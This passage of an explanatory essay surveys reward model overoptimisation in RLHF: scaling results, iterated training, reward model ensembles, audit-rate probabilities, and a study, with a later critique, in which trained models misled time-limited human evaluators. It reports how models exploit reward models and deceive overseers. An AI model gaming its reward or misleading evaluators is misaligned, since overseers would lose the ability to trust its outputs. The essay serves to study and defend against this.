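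More ratings allow more optimisation, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a model with 70 billion parameters. The highest true score they could reach grew roughly as √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log *M*), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. In their theory, the limit on KL divergence should also grow with log *M*, so a developer who collects ten times as many ratings should raise the limit by a fixed amount rather than multiply it by ten.

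It helps to collect the new ratings on the system's *latest* outputs, as Christiano and colleagues did. Suppose a developer splits the distance *d* into *k* rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh ratings before each one. If every round follows the reinforcement learning formula with the same α and β, the total gain is

*k* × (*d*/*k*)(α − β log(*d*/*k*)) = *d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*).

Over *k* rounds, the fresh ratings add β*d* log *k*, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. Gao and colleagues expected this formula to stop holding after some number of rounds.

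*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds, again with a larger model providing the ratings in place of people. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the gains mostly levelled off after the third, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Training each reward model on the ratings from all the rounds so far worked far better than the alternatives. Restarting from the original model each round was also safer, because a model that had learned to exploit one reward model often failed to recover later.

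### Several predictors

Another remedy is to train several reward models and average their scores, or use the lowest score. An answer then has to score well with all of them. This works to the extent that their errors differ. In the example with normal errors, suppose that half of the error variance is common to every reward model. Averaging a very large number of them would raise the correlation from 0.6 to 0.73 and the expected true score of the top item from 1.9 to 2.4. Perfect predictions would raise that score to 3.24.

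Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that groups of reward models did better than single ones, and that groups whose members were *pretrained* separately (pretraining is the long first stage of training on general text) did better than groups that differed only in the final stage. But some ways of getting an undeserved high score worked on every member of a group. Reward models trained on the same ratings tend to share any mistakes that those ratings cause.

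Disagreement between reward models could also show which outputs people should check, but the evidence for this is weak. Christiano and colleagues chose their comparisons this way and found that on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a later experiment with language models in which it did no better than random choice. If all the reward models make the same mistake, they will agree, and this method won't flag the output for checking.

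### How often random audits catch a failure

Random audits can catch failures whether or not the reward models detect them. If people check each output with probability *r*, they miss all *k* occurrences of a failure with probability (1 − *r*)^*k*. At a 10% audit rate, the chance of missing a failure that occurs five times is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

| Times the failure occurs | Chance of escaping, 1% audited | Chance of escaping, 10% audited | Chance of escaping, 50% audited |
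|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| 5 | 95% | 59% | 3% |
| 50 | 61% | 0.5% | almost none |
| 500 | 0.7% | almost none | almost none |

If a system produces a million outputs and five are disastrous, people could check 100,000 at random and still have a 59% chance of missing all five. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, they would have to check 45% of the outputs. These percentages would be about the same if the five were among a larger number of outputs.

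Audits work much better against habits that training reinforces than against rare failures that do their harm the first time, before anyone can respond. If a trick earns high predicted scores, training makes it more common. When people audit 10% of outputs, they have a 95% chance of seeing the trick by its 29th occurrence, which is early in a run with a million outputs. They can then correct the reward model before the trick becomes widespread.

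A developer could also feed the audits directly into the reward. An unaudited output would earn its predicted score, and an audited one would earn

predicted score + (verdict − predicted score)/*r*.

The correction for averages can also be applied to single outputs. Suppose a trick earns a predicted score of 1 when the real verdict is 0, and people audit 10% of outputs. The trick earns 1 point when it isn't audited and 1 − 1/0.1 = −9 points when it is, so its average score is zero, which matches the real verdict. As with averages, this holds however bad the reward model is.

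The drawback is noisy rewards. At a 1% audit rate, the same trick would earn −99 points when caught, and a few such results could dominate a training step. The number of audits is also a problem. In Liu and colleagues' longest runs, the judge graded more than a million answers, so a 10% audit rate would have required over 100,000 human verdicts.

### When the evaluator is misled too

Both kinds of audit assume that the evaluator can recognise a bad output. Training on predicted approval may make bad outputs harder to recognise, because whatever leads the reward model to overrate an answer may also mislead a person.

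Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). One language model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a story or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more if they were right. After the models were trained, the evaluators' approval rate was 6 to 14 percentage points higher, but the outputs were hardly more correct. In one of the two story set-ups, evaluators approved 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards.

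*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious faults in the story experiments. The software had cut the stories so short that, for more than 85% of the questions, the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model was never given the stories, so it could not check the answers. Training under these conditions could teach the model little except how to sound right.

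They repeated one of the story set-ups with the full text, a newer language model and a prompt to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had fallen in the original experiment. When they used the newer model with the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall. The missing text therefore explains why the original model failed to improve, but may not fully explain why it got worse.

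Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their results make it doubtful that ordinary training has as large an effect as Wen and colleagues reported. But the evaluators in the original study did approve more wrong answers after training. That study is probably best read as evidence about what happens when a system cannot do a task and its reward model cannot detect wrong answers. Developers could face the same situation with tasks at the limit of a system's ability, even if they give it all the text.

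A misled evaluator makes audits weaker than their rate suggests. If evaluators approve a share *f* of the bad outputs they check, a failure that occurs *k* times escapes with probability

(1 − *r*(1 − *f*))^*k*.

With a 10% audit rate and five failures, the chance that all five escape detection is 59% for a perfect evaluator, 74% for one who approves 41% of bad outputs, and 84% for one who approves 65%. More audits would help only if the evaluator's mistakes were independent. If the evaluator always approves one kind of bad answer, the approval rate *f* is 1 for that kind, and it escapes even when people check every output.

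The correct answers in the story experiment came from several readers who had no time limit. A developer could reserve that kind of slow evaluation for the audits and use quick ratings to train the reward model. If the system learned to produce answers that pass a three-minute check, those answers would still have to pass a much more careful reading in the audits.
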